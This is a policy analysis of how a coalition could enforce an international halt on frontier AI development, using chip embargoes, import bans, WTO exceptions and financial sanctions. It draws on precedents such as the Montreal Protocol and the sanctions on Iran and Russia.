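### How much gets through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete almost five training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. They are probably scattered among many owners, which makes them less useful for one huge run but no less useful for many small ones.

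Even the lowest estimate is too high for a strict halt. In 100 days, ten thousand chips could perform 34 runs of 10^24 FLOP, with about 290 chips for each run. An embargo with some leaks can still slow a rival's largest projects, because the rival needs tens of thousands of chips in one place and pays more for each, but the embargo cannot keep every group of 290 chips out of a large country.

The trade in rented chips is probably bigger, though public figures show it only indirectly. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of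 it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, but some belonged to Microsoft and other American firms. The figure also doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers.

Rented chips are an easier problem for a coalition than smuggled ones. They are at known locations in countries that want to keep buying hardware, and an operator can cut off a customer in minutes. Once a chip has been smuggled, the coalition can no longer control it, and its new owner has good reason to hide it.

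### Chips that outsiders already have

An embargo affects only future deliveries, but chips that outsiders bought before it began are also a danger. The number of unmonitored chips matters for a halt, even if they are a small share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues therefore reject the argument that the coalition could ignore these older chips because new ones will soon outnumber them.

That number is already large for China. Reuters reported that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. With that many chips, a company could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days and one of 10^26 in about ten months. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, could perform about 20 runs of 10^26 in 100 days. The coalition could not keep them out of the mainland, because Beijing decides whether to admit them.

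Algorithms can improve faster than old chips fail and lose their value. Suppose that each year an embargoed country loses a quarter of its chips and can't replace them, while better algorithms triple what each remaining chip can do. Its effective computing power would still grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. It would shrink only if the country lost more than two-thirds of its chips annually.

The embargo would still make a large difference. If the same country could have doubled its stock of chips every year by buying or making them, its effective computing power would have grown sixfold annually. After four years, the embargo would leave it with about one-fiftieth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, but 26 times as much as when the embargo began.

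## Closing members' markets to outside AI

A chip embargo has the least effect on countries that make their own chips or have already stockpiled them. Members could also put pressure on those countries through a market-access condition, admitting AI products only from countries that have joined the coalition or meet its standards. This would also protect companies that obey the halt from outside competitors that, MIRI fears, would skimp on safety to charge lower prices.

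### How far a ban could reach

The countries negotiating the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had to decide whether to restrict trade with non-members only in the banned chemicals, or also in products containing them and products made using them. A halt coalition would face similar choices.

| What members refuse to import | Ozone example | AI example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | Chemicals such as CFCs | A non-member's chatbot or cloud service | Users can download some models for free |
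| Products that contain it | Refrigerators | Cars or phones that run a non-member's model | Inspectors have to examine software |
| Products made with it | Circuit boards cleaned with CFCs | A drug or engine designed with the model's help | The product carries no trace of the model |

UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* lists a 1993 decision by the ozone treaty's members that the broadest ban, on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, was not feasible. Tracing the use of AI would be harder still, because an engineer can design an engine with a model's advice and leave no sign of it in the finished engine for a customs officer to find.

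### Certifying countries instead of products

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, avoid much of this problem by judging the country a product comes from. Their plan has five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards, and each gives a regulator the power to apply them at home.
2. They create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write detailed standards and keep them up to date.
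3. The IAIO audits countries, not companies. It checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
4. Members pass laws against importing goods if any uncertified country supplied AI used in making them. They can also stop exporting chips and models to those countries.
5. After a period of notice, the IAIO certifies only countries that have passed these trade laws.

The last step is optional, but it addresses Barrett's worry that members won't bear the cost of their own sanctions. Normally each government has to find the political will to punish an outsider, but under this step a government that kept trading with the outsider would risk losing its own certificate. Members would therefore have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict agreement would be harder to start, and that the departure of one large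 market could lead others to weaken or abandon it. If that market were the United States, a change of president might be enough to make it leave.

The plan copies arrangements in other industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that supervision falls short. China and the European Union have related rules. An international task force reviews countries' laws against money laundering and publishes lists of those with weak controls. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they add that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

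These cases show that governments will change their laws to keep access to important markets. They are less informative about a halt, because every major power wants safe air travel and can have it without giving up its airlines.

Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence to train frontier AI models above a level such as 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft would ban training. A halt coalition could keep their certification system and replace the licence with the ban.

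It would have to change two other features of the plan, however. The plan leaves inspections of AI companies to their own governments, partly to protect trade secrets. A small country could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies instead, but China would inspect its own, which would do little to reassure anyone who expects it to cheat. The plan also exempts AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A government could therefore move a superintelligence project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

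### A tariff on everything an outsider sells

Members could avoid tracing AI altogether by taxing all of an outsider's exports. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this kind of penalty for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each club member would set a carbon price, through a tax or tradable permits, at or above an agreed minimum. Club members would then charge the same percentage tariff on all goods from countries that stayed out.

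He preferred this to taxing the carbon used to make each import, because most emissions come from goods and services that are never traded internationally. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon tax on those exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A tax on AI exports would have the same weakness if a country used most of its AI at home.

Nordhaus gives an example in which the other rich countries have joined and the agreed carbon price is $25 a ton. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. The tariff gives it a strong reason to join, partly to avoid paying the tariff but mostly to collect it from countries still outside.

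He then divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. These are some of the results:

| Agreed carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable membership |
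| $100 | 10% | Still not all |

A higher carbon price raises the cost of membership but not the cost of facing the tariff. At $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than join. And because few countries join, few charge the tariff, which further weakens the penalty for staying out.

A halt resembles the $100 club more than the $25 one. In the model, a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods costs China 0.018% of its national income, so a 10% tariff would cost 0.18% if the loss grew in proportion. Several large economies acting together could multiply that loss, but a government that expects superintelligence to make its country economically dominant would probably still accept it.

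The model also assumes that nobody retaliates, and Nordhaus wants trade law to prohibit retaliation. But in the 2025 trade war, China answered a 145% American tariff with a 125% tariff of its own.

Another assumption is that penalties benefit the countries imposing them. A modest tariff can benefit them by raising revenue and pushing down the prices foreign sellers charge, but a ban on AI services raises no revenue and deprives the members' own citizens of services they want.

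The most serious difference is that one capable outsider can undo an AI halt, while a climate club with 13 of 15 regions would still do a great deal of good. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, and he notes that one would raise different problems for club design. His results are therefore good evidence that modest penalties can bring many countries into an inexpensive agreement, but weak evidence that such penalties could bring in a determined developer of superintelligence.

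### What trade clauses did for two treaties

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can penalize non-members through trade and still attract every country. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries ratified it at first, including all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and membership became universal in 2009.

It is unknown how many countries joined because of the trade clauses. Brack, who studied the clauses, found that even the negotiators disagreed about their purpose. Some had mainly wanted to increase membership, while others had wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. South Korea is often cited as a country the clauses helped persuade, because it exported goods such as refrigerators and cars and risked losing customers. But China and India joined only after rich countries agreed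 in 1990 to help pay for the transition. Because the clauses and the money arrived within a few years of each other, their effects are hard to separate.

Brack explains that the treaty also let a non-member keep trading if it submitted data and the members agreed that it was complying. An AI coalition could make the same exception for a government that accepted inspections but could not sign, which would be particularly useful for Taiwan.

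One of the treaty's main strengths was that its first members included every major producer, so countries outside it could do little harm beyond gradually increasing production. An allied coalition that started without China would lack this strength because it would leave out a major producer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also restricts trade with non-members. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading with them in certain chemicals that have industrial uses but could also help make weapons. Members must also obtain assurances about the final use of certain more common chemicals before exporting them to a non-member.

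These rules helped win over the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The American chemical industry lobbied for ratification, warning that it could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect. This is encouraging for a middle-power coalition because a trade rule gave companies in a superpower a reason to press their government to join. However, the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining required little further sacrifice.

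Countries that cared more about the weapons were harder to persuade to join. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not members, more than 20 years after the trade ban began. Syria joined only in 2013, under threat of American military strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. About 190 countries are members, but there is no reliable count of how many joined because of the trade rules.

These treaties suggest that trade clauses work best on countries that have commercial reasons to join and no strong reason to refuse. Negotiators keep proposing such clauses. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), written for the plastics treaty talks, recommends trade restrictions to encourage ratification and to deny free-riders an advantage.

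### How much outside developers would lose

Chinese developers probably earn too little abroad for a ban on their AI services to put much pressure on Beijing. Few publish their foreign sales, but MiniMax, a Shanghai company, had to before listing in Hong Kong. In the first nine months of 2025 it took in about $53 million, more than 70% of it from outside mainland China, and lost about $512 million.

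Even if all its foreign customers had lived in member countries, losing them would have cost MiniMax roughly $40 million, less than a tenth of its existing losses. Its sales have probably grown since, and its investors hope for much larger sales in the future. A ban might therefore hurt the company more by making it harder to raise money than by reducing its current income.

Other developers depend even less on foreign AI customers. A hedge fund finances DeepSeek, while Alibaba and ByteDance pay for AI with profits from shopping and advertising. Members could also threaten to shut out ByteDance's TikTok or Alibaba's online shops, but that would turn an AI rule into a much broader trade dispute.

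Members have more leverage through trade in ordinary goods than through trade in AI services. In 2024 China sold just over $500 billion of goods to the United States and a similar amount to the European Union. A 5% tariff on that trade would raise about $50 billion a year if sales did not fall. If Chinese companies sold $1 billion of AI services a year in the same markets (an invented figure), a complete ban on those services would affect a fiftieth as much money as the tariff.

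American developers have more to lose from closed markets because they sell subscriptions and business services around the world. A middle-power coalition could therefore put commercial pressure on them, and they might lobby Washington. But the coalition's members rely on the same services and would have to give them up.

### What existing bans have done

Several governments restricted DeepSeek's chatbot over privacy and security concerns after it became popular in January 2025. Most of the restrictions were narrow.

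| Government | Restriction in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| South Korea | New downloads stopped in February and resumed in April |
| Australia | No DeepSeek products on federal government devices |
| Taiwan | No use by government agencies |
| Czech Republic | No use in public administration |

South Korea's case is the closest to a market-access condition. Regulators objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data, the company changed its practices, and the app returned. This suggests that a developer may accept local rules to keep a market, but rewriting a privacy policy is a much smaller concession than stopping development of more powerful models.

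The other restrictions left most private use alone, and they covered DeepSeek's own app and services more effectively than the model behind them. Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 model on their clouds within days of it becoming famous, so customers could use a Chinese model without sending data to China. None of these governments was trying to slow DeepSeek's research, and there is no sign that they did.

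### Models that people can download

R1 was available this way because it is an open-weight model, so anyone can copy it and run it without dealing with DeepSeek again. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, takes up about 700 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable drive. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products.

Members could still restrict large-scale use. They could bar cloud companies from hosting a banned model, carmakers from installing it, and government contractors from relying on it. They could also require app stores and model-sharing websites to remove it. A bank or hospital that expects audits would probably obey.

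A halt would make these rules easier to enforce, because inspectors would already be monitoring the large data centers needed to serve AI to millions of people. Inspectors could also check which models those data centers were running.

Small-scale use would be much harder to stop. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than enough to hold DeepSeek-V3. A company could therefore run the model without inspectors seeing it and use it to help with banned research, though the draft's other limits would still apply to any training.

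Even perfect enforcement might put little pressure on the developer. A company that gives its model away loses no sales when another country bans free copies. It could lose influence and paying customers for related services, but it might care less about those than about being first to build superintelligence. An import ban on open-weight models can therefore reduce some dangers inside the coalition while giving the outsider little reason to join.

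### Whether trade law would allow it

A government whose products were shut out could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which normally forbids its members from discriminating between one another's goods. The WTO's treaties contain exceptions that a coalition could use to defend a ban.

One exception permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or protectionism in disguise. According to Trager and colleagues, judges would consider:

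- how important the goal is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how severely it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive measure would do

Trager and colleagues think AI controls would probably pass if they followed international standards and reduced the danger. Preventing human extinction would certainly count as an important goal, but a coalition would find it harder to show that banning a harmless translation service contributed to it.

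The coalition could strengthen its case by certifying any country that met the standard, whether or not it had joined. In a dispute over shrimp fishing that killed sea turtles, the United States lost in 1998 partly because it demanded that other countries adopt essentially the American programme. It won in 2001 after agreeing to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well. Trade law also favours standards written by bodies that every WTO member may join, so a coalition that permanently excluded China would have a weaker case.

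The security exception looks broader because it lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. But a 2019 ruling on Russian restrictions against Ukraine narrowed it by letting judges check whether one of the situations listed in the exception, such as war or another emergency in international relations, really existed. In 2022, panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium met this test. Founders would therefore have to argue that a race to superintelligence was such an emergency, which would be difficult if some of them had recently taken part in it.

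A general tariff like the one Nordhaus studied would be harder to defend, since it would cover shoes and furniture as well as AI. He thinks governments should change trade law openly instead of trying to fit the tariff into existing exceptions. WTO members normally make these changes by consensus, so China could block one aimed at it.

A ruling against the coalition might not stop it. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. The United States appealed the steel rulings to that body, so they never became binding. The loser of an AI case could do the same. But ignoring trade law would make the coalition's rules look less legitimate to countries it hopes will join, and would give others an excuse to ignore trade law too.

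### What a ban would cost members' own users

Companies in likely member countries already use Chinese models because they are cheap and often good enough. Airbnb's CEO, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer-service agent. Under a ban, such a company would have to rebuild its product around another model and perhaps pay more to run it.

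At first, members would lose little by banning outside models, since American models would do almost everything the banned ones did. The loss would grow as outsiders' models overtook members' own. After a few years, people in member countries might know that a hospital abroad had a much better diagnostic system than theirs, or that foreign competitors could write software at half the cost.

Members could limit the damage by admitting narrow medical or scientific tools after inspecting them, much as the MIRI draft exempts some applications from its halt. They could also share their existing models cheaply with one another. Neither measure would help much with general AI, because the best foreign product would be the kind the coalition was trying to stop.

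## Financial and secondary sanctions

An outside developer would lose some customers if the coalition banned its AI products. Financial sanctions could also deprive it of the investors, builders and suppliers it needs for its next data centre. They might delay the project even if the developer's government never changed its mind, or they might hurt the wider economy until that government agreed to join the halt. Delaying the project is easier than persuading the government to join, but it only postpones the danger.

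### What each measure would stop

Suppose a company in a non-member country wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. It plans a data centre with 29,000 H100s, which cost about $900 million, and expects to spend another $600 million on the building, power and cooling. A foreign pension fund will provide part of the money, and foreign banks will lend the rest in dollars. Members could respond with any of these measures, from the mildest to the most forceful:

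| Measure | What it would stop | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Investment ban | The pension fund's stake, if the fund is in a member country | Ask its own government or investors elsewhere for money |
| Trade blacklist | Purchases of chips, cooling equipment and software from members | Buy through a middleman or a new subsidiary |
| Asset freeze | Use of its bank accounts in member countries, and contracts with their insurers, lawyers and cloud companies | Keep its money and sign its contracts elsewhere |
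| Loss of dollar banking | Loan payments and foreign purchases in dollars | Pay in yuan or cryptocurrency |
| Secondary sanctions | Work by builders, banks, cloud companies and suppliers in third countries | Rely on companies that do no business with members |

Since January 2025, the United States has forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than 10^25 FLOP. A ban like this hurts a start-up much more than a profitable company such as ByteDance.

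Blacklists, including the chip licences described earlier, are easy to dodge if they name only the parent company. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by listed firms. Within weeks, it postponed the rule for a year in exchange for China delaying new export controls, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025).

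An asset freeze goes further by forbidding almost all dealings with the company. Governments often give businesses a short period to end their contracts. In October 2026, for example, the US Treasury gave businesses about a month to end their dealings with a law firm and a shipping manager that it accused of helping Iran, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

Taking away dollar banking puts pressure on the company's bank. Banks outside the United States usually make dollar payments through correspondent accounts at American banks, and the Treasury can order American banks to close those accounts. The Treasury proposed doing this to Banque Misr UAE over the bank's alleged role in getting dollars to Iran, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions*. Most banks would rather drop one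 data centre than risk a closure that would hurt every customer who needs dollars.

Secondary sanctions penalize companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. A Korean generator maker or a Singaporean cloud company would have to choose between the sanctioned customer and its business with coalition members. In October 2026 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it could penalize them at any time, without notice, for dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks. Secondary sanctions can also target whole countries. A US law signed in September allows tariffs of up to 100% on countries that import Russian oil or gas, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026).

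A coalition without the United States could not cut anyone off from the dollar. European members could exclude banks from the euro and from SWIFT, the Belgian network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They did this to Iranian banks in 2012 and to several Russian ones in 2022. But a coalition of middle powers that used sanctions to stop an American developer would be sanctioning the country that issues the world's main currency.

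### How often sanctions change policy

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studies 174 sanctions episodes since 1914, counted as 204 cases because some had more than one target or goal. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more.

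Seventy cases, or 34%, passed this test. The test isn't demanding, since a score of 9 can mean that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that the country only partly achieved. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer gives a similar rate for 224 episodes and calls these standards "tolerant".

| Goal of the sanctions | Success in all cases | Against adversaries | Against autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
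| Modest change, such as freeing a prisoner | 51% | 13% | 39% |
| Change of government | 31% | 15% | 23% |
| Ending a minor military adventure | 21% | 0% | 33% |
| Weakening an enemy's military | 31% | 40% | 37% |
| Other major change of policy | 30% | 0% | 9% |
| All goals | 34% | 19% | 28% |

Some of these groups contain only a few cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The 40% figure for weakening an enemy's military also depends heavily on cases from the two world wars. Across all goals, seven of the nine successes against adversaries involved force or the threat of it. A demand that China stop developing frontier AI would be closest to the "other major change" category, where sanctions against adversaries and autocracies have succeeded least often.

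In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) rechecked an earlier edition of the study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted five, or about 4% of all cases. He attributed 18 to force, found no real concession in eight, classified six as trade disputes or other cases that weren't sanctions, and judged the evidence unclear in three. For example, the earlier edition had counted India's 1948 sanctions on the state of Hyderabad as a success, although Indian troops conquered it in four days.

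Hufbauer and colleagues counted sanctions as successful if they helped, even when a country also used force, while Pape counted them only if they explained the result better than anything else did. He gives sanctions no credit when force settled the matter, even if they made force more effective, so his 4% is a low estimate of their total value. It is the more relevant figure for a coalition that has ruled out war.

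Pape also separates coercion from economic warfare, which weakens an opponent without necessarily changing its mind. Delaying the data centre would be economic warfare. Sanctions could therefore give a halt more time even in cases that Pape would rightly call failures of coercion.

Both counts may miss governments that give in before anyone imposes sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* describes a dataset that also includes threats. Suppose 100 governments are threatened with sanctions and 30 give in immediately. The other 70 face sanctions, and 14 of them give in later. The success rate is 20% among governments that faced sanctions, but 44% among all those threatened.

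A coalition's sanctions may therefore work best as a threat, since any government that still refuses after they begin has already shown that the threat was not enough. The larger datasets also include many trade disputes, in which a government has much less at stake than it would in giving up superintelligence.

### What happened in Iran, North Korea and Russia

| Case | Aim | Who took part | Economic damage | Effect on the target's programme |
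|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2006–2015 | Limit its nuclear programme | The UN, with an American and European squeeze on oil and banking | Oil exports fell by more than half | It grew until the 2015 deal cut it back |
| Iran, since 2018 | Stricter nuclear limits, and an end to its missile programme and support for militias | Mainly the United States, until UN sanctions returned in 2025 | Recession and high inflation, though China kept buying oil | Iran enriched uranium far beyond the 2015 limit |
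| North Korea, since 2006 | Give up nuclear weapons | The UN, including China, with patchy enforcement | Exports fell by more than 80% in 2018 | It carried out six nuclear tests and built more weapons |
| Russia, since 2022 | End its invasion of Ukraine and weaken its army | The United States, Europe, Japan and others, but not China or India | The economy shrank by about 1% in 2022, then grew | It kept fighting and increased arms production |

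Iran before 2015 is the most encouraging case for a coalition, but sanctions alone did not stop its nuclear programme. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when UN sanctions began in December 2006, and about 19,000 by 2013. Under the 2015 deal, Iran then removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief.

Before the 2015 nuclear deal, major buyers of Iranian oil, including China and India, had cut their purchases under American pressure. The deal also let Iran keep a small enrichment programme, so its leaders could accept it without giving up everything they had built. A halt that allows existing AI offers a similar compromise, though it may not appeal to a government that wants superintelligence.

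Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Renewed American sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy, but Iran responded by breaking the deal's limits. By June 2025 it had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% that the deal allowed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Uranium for bombs is enriched to about 90%.

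Israel and the United States then bombed the nuclear sites, and Iran shut inspectors out of them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reports that European powers restored UN sanctions that autumn. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after another American and Israeli war against Iran, inspectors still could not say where the uranium was. Losing sight of a rival's programme would be especially harmful to an AI halt that relies on inspections.

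North Korea shows how much hardship a determined government can impose on its people to keep a weapon. The country also raises money in ways that ordinary trade sanctions don't reach. In November 2025 the United States sanctioned North Korean bankers and bank representatives, some working in China or Russia, for laundering money from cybercrime and other schemes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025).

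Russia's case is the best guide to sanctions on a large economy. Sanctioning countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, but it could still sell oil to China and India. Ships that carry sanctioned oil can also buy false papers. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes a network, accused of helping Iran export oil, that offered ship registrations on behalf of countries including landlocked Eswatini. A sanctioned AI developer would find advanced chips, or the engineers who service chipmaking machines, harder to replace than Russia found its oil customers, but it might need only one secret purchase.

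### China can retaliate

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, applies the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for successful economic pressure. The target must need the trade more than the country restricting it does, and must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere. The demand must also be small enough to accept, because no economic loss will make a state give up something it considers vital. The essay argues that American pressure on China in the past decade met none of these conditions. Advanced chips come closest to meeting the second, but a demand to stop frontier AI could easily fail the third.

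China's strongest reply is to withhold minerals. It refines 91% of the rare earths used in magnets, which go into cars, weapons and industrial machines, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In December 2024, after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to it. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

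Magnet shortages soon threatened factories around the world, which effectively gave Beijing an advantage in trade talks, according to NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, covering products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened a 100% tariff in response, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports.

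The two countries agreed to a truce at the end of that month. The United States reduced tariffs, and China postponed its October controls but kept its April ones, according to Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025). Semafor adds that new American supply deals would take years to produce any minerals. An allied coalition that sanctioned China before then would risk shortages in its own factories.

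The truce was barely holding in late November 2026. China had extended its pause on the October controls until 10 January 2027 and on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January. Ordinary licensing rules and a ban on sales to the American military remained, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Washington had just announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. China had also threatened to retaliate against the new American rule on rented chips, which it said broke an understanding between Trump and Xi, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

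China can punish companies for obeying foreign sanctions. In May 2026 it used a 2021 measure for the first time, ordering companies to ignore American sanctions on five refiners accused of buying Iranian oil. An April decree exposes foreign companies to fines, frozen assets and limits on trade if they enforce sanctions that China considers unlawful, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Как Китай расширяет комплекс мер по противодействию западным санкциям* (2026).

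If the hypothetical data centre were in China, the Korean generator maker could lose access to dollars if it supplied the centre, or face Chinese penalties if it refused. According to gCaptain's *China Orders Firms to Defy U.S. Sanctions*, companies can apply to Beijing for an exemption, and banks can make payments in yuan, which are harder for American officials to see.

Neither government escalated the May dispute as far as it could have. About a week later, the United States sanctioned 12 more people and companies over Iranian oil sales to China, according to The Indian Express' *China slams US sanctions against 12 Iran-linked entities as 'illicit'*, but Trump still visited Beijing that week. The United States has been more cautious with banks. National Law Review counted nine new American sanctions over Iran on banks and other financial businesses in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates,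 Lebanon, Russia and Iran, but none in China, the largest buyer of Iranian oil.

China has also responded to narrow sanctions over AI. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's AI secrets. A week later China published draft rules that would let it bar foreign companies accused of stealing Chinese secrets from investing or trading in China, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Both sides could probably tolerate measures on this scale. Cutting a major Chinese bank off from the dollar would be far more serious, but a coalition would need measures of that kind to change Beijing's policy rather than delay a few companies.

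### Why a small host is easier to persuade

A small country that hosts foreign developers has much less at stake. It gets rent, taxes and some jobs from a data centre, but any superintelligence built there would belong to somebody else. Suppose the host gains $200 million a year from the data centre and exports $40 billion of goods a year to coalition members. A 2% penalty on those exports could cost it up to $800 million a year, so it should close the data centre even if it doubts that AI is dangerous.

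A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre has few ways to retaliate, and its banks probably need dollars. Closing the data centre is closer to a modest change than a major one, and sanctions achieved modest changes about half the time. Friendly countries gave in more often than hostile ones, partly because they had more trade and aid to lose.

The developer might then move to another country. Members would have to make the same threat to each possible host, and a host with a powerful protector could refuse. Moving thousands of chips and finding a new power supply would still delay the developer by months. Sanctions on hosts are therefore useful against a company that needs a host country, but much less useful against a large country building AI at home.

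### What relief would have to offer

A sanctioned government will join only if it expects joining to end the sanctions. In the earlier example, racing is worth 2 to a government, and joining is worth 2.5 if the coalition also stops its rival. If the government thinks the coalition is 60% likely to stop the rival, joining is worth 1.5 on average, so it keeps racing.

Now suppose sanctions lower the government's payoff by 1, so that racing is worth only 1. If the government is sure joining would end the sanctions, it should join. If it expects them to continue anyway, joining is worth only 0.5 and it should keep racing. To prefer joining, it must think relief is more than 50% likely. If weaker sanctions lowered its payoff by only 0.6, it would need to be at least 83% sure. Doubt about relief therefore reduces the pressure to join, just as a weaker penalty would.

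Iran's experience gives governments good reason to doubt promises of sanctions relief. Even before Trump left the nuclear deal, many European banks avoided Iran because other American sanctions remained in force. A coalition would have to state which sanctions would end and persuade banks that they could safely return. China would probably also ask for an end to older chip controls. Members might hesitate, because they adopted those controls partly to weaken China's military.

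The coalition could make its promise to lift sanctions more credible by lifting them in steps. It could return some frozen assets when a country declared its large chip clusters, restore dollar banking once inspectors had checked them, and then open its markets. Quick penalties for cheating would protect members, as the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions did in the Iran deal. MIRI's draft requires members to end any cyber or military action once the dangerous work stops. The coalition could write the same promise about sanctions into members' laws, so that a new president could not withdraw it alone.

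### Whether sanctions can work in time

Governments can impose sanctions quickly. The US Treasury can freeze assets on the day it names a company. According to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), the Treasury's November 2026 order cutting off MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange it linked to Russian money laundering, takes effect 30 days after publication.

Changing a government's policy takes much longer. More than eight years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the 2015 deal. After Europe's oil embargo took full effect in July 2012, Iran took almost 17 months to accept interim limits. ChinaTalk put Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. Sanctions that worked as fast as the embargo could therefore come too late to stop China from overtaking an allied coalition that had halted. Sanctions would have a better chance of working in time against a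 country several years behind.

The effect of sanctions on the hypothetical data centre depends on how far the project has got. If the chips have not arrived, losing a bank, a builder or a supplier could delay it by months. Once the chips are running, the company mostly needs electricity and staff, which it can pay for in local currency. A training run of 100 days could finish before sanctions made much difference.

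Members would therefore do better to pass the necessary laws and publish their penalties before anyone starts building, as the middle-power plan proposes. Banks and builders might then refuse the work from the start. But a warning also gives the target time to prepare. Russia, for example, had moved much of its reserves out of dollars before 2022, although the sanctioning countries still froze about half of the total.

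## Holding back while rivals keep developing

Sanctions, chip controls and import bans all take time to work. An allied coalition that had already halted might have to wait as long as the 17 months Iran spent under the oil embargo while Chinese developers carried on, so the length of its lead would matter a great deal.

### The catch-up formula

Suppose the members halt with a lead of L months, measured at the frontier's pace before the halt. If the rival moves at a fraction r of that pace, it catches up after L/r months.

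| Lead when members halt (L) | Rival keeps the old pace (r = 1) | Half the pace (r = 0.5) | A third of the pace (r = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 54 months |

If the members have a four-month lead and the rival continues at full pace, they can hold back for four months before it catches up. If they can halve the rival's pace, they have eight months. If they start 18 months ahead and slow the rival to a third of its pace, they have 54 months, or four and a half years. Only the last would be long enough for a negotiation as slow as Iran's.

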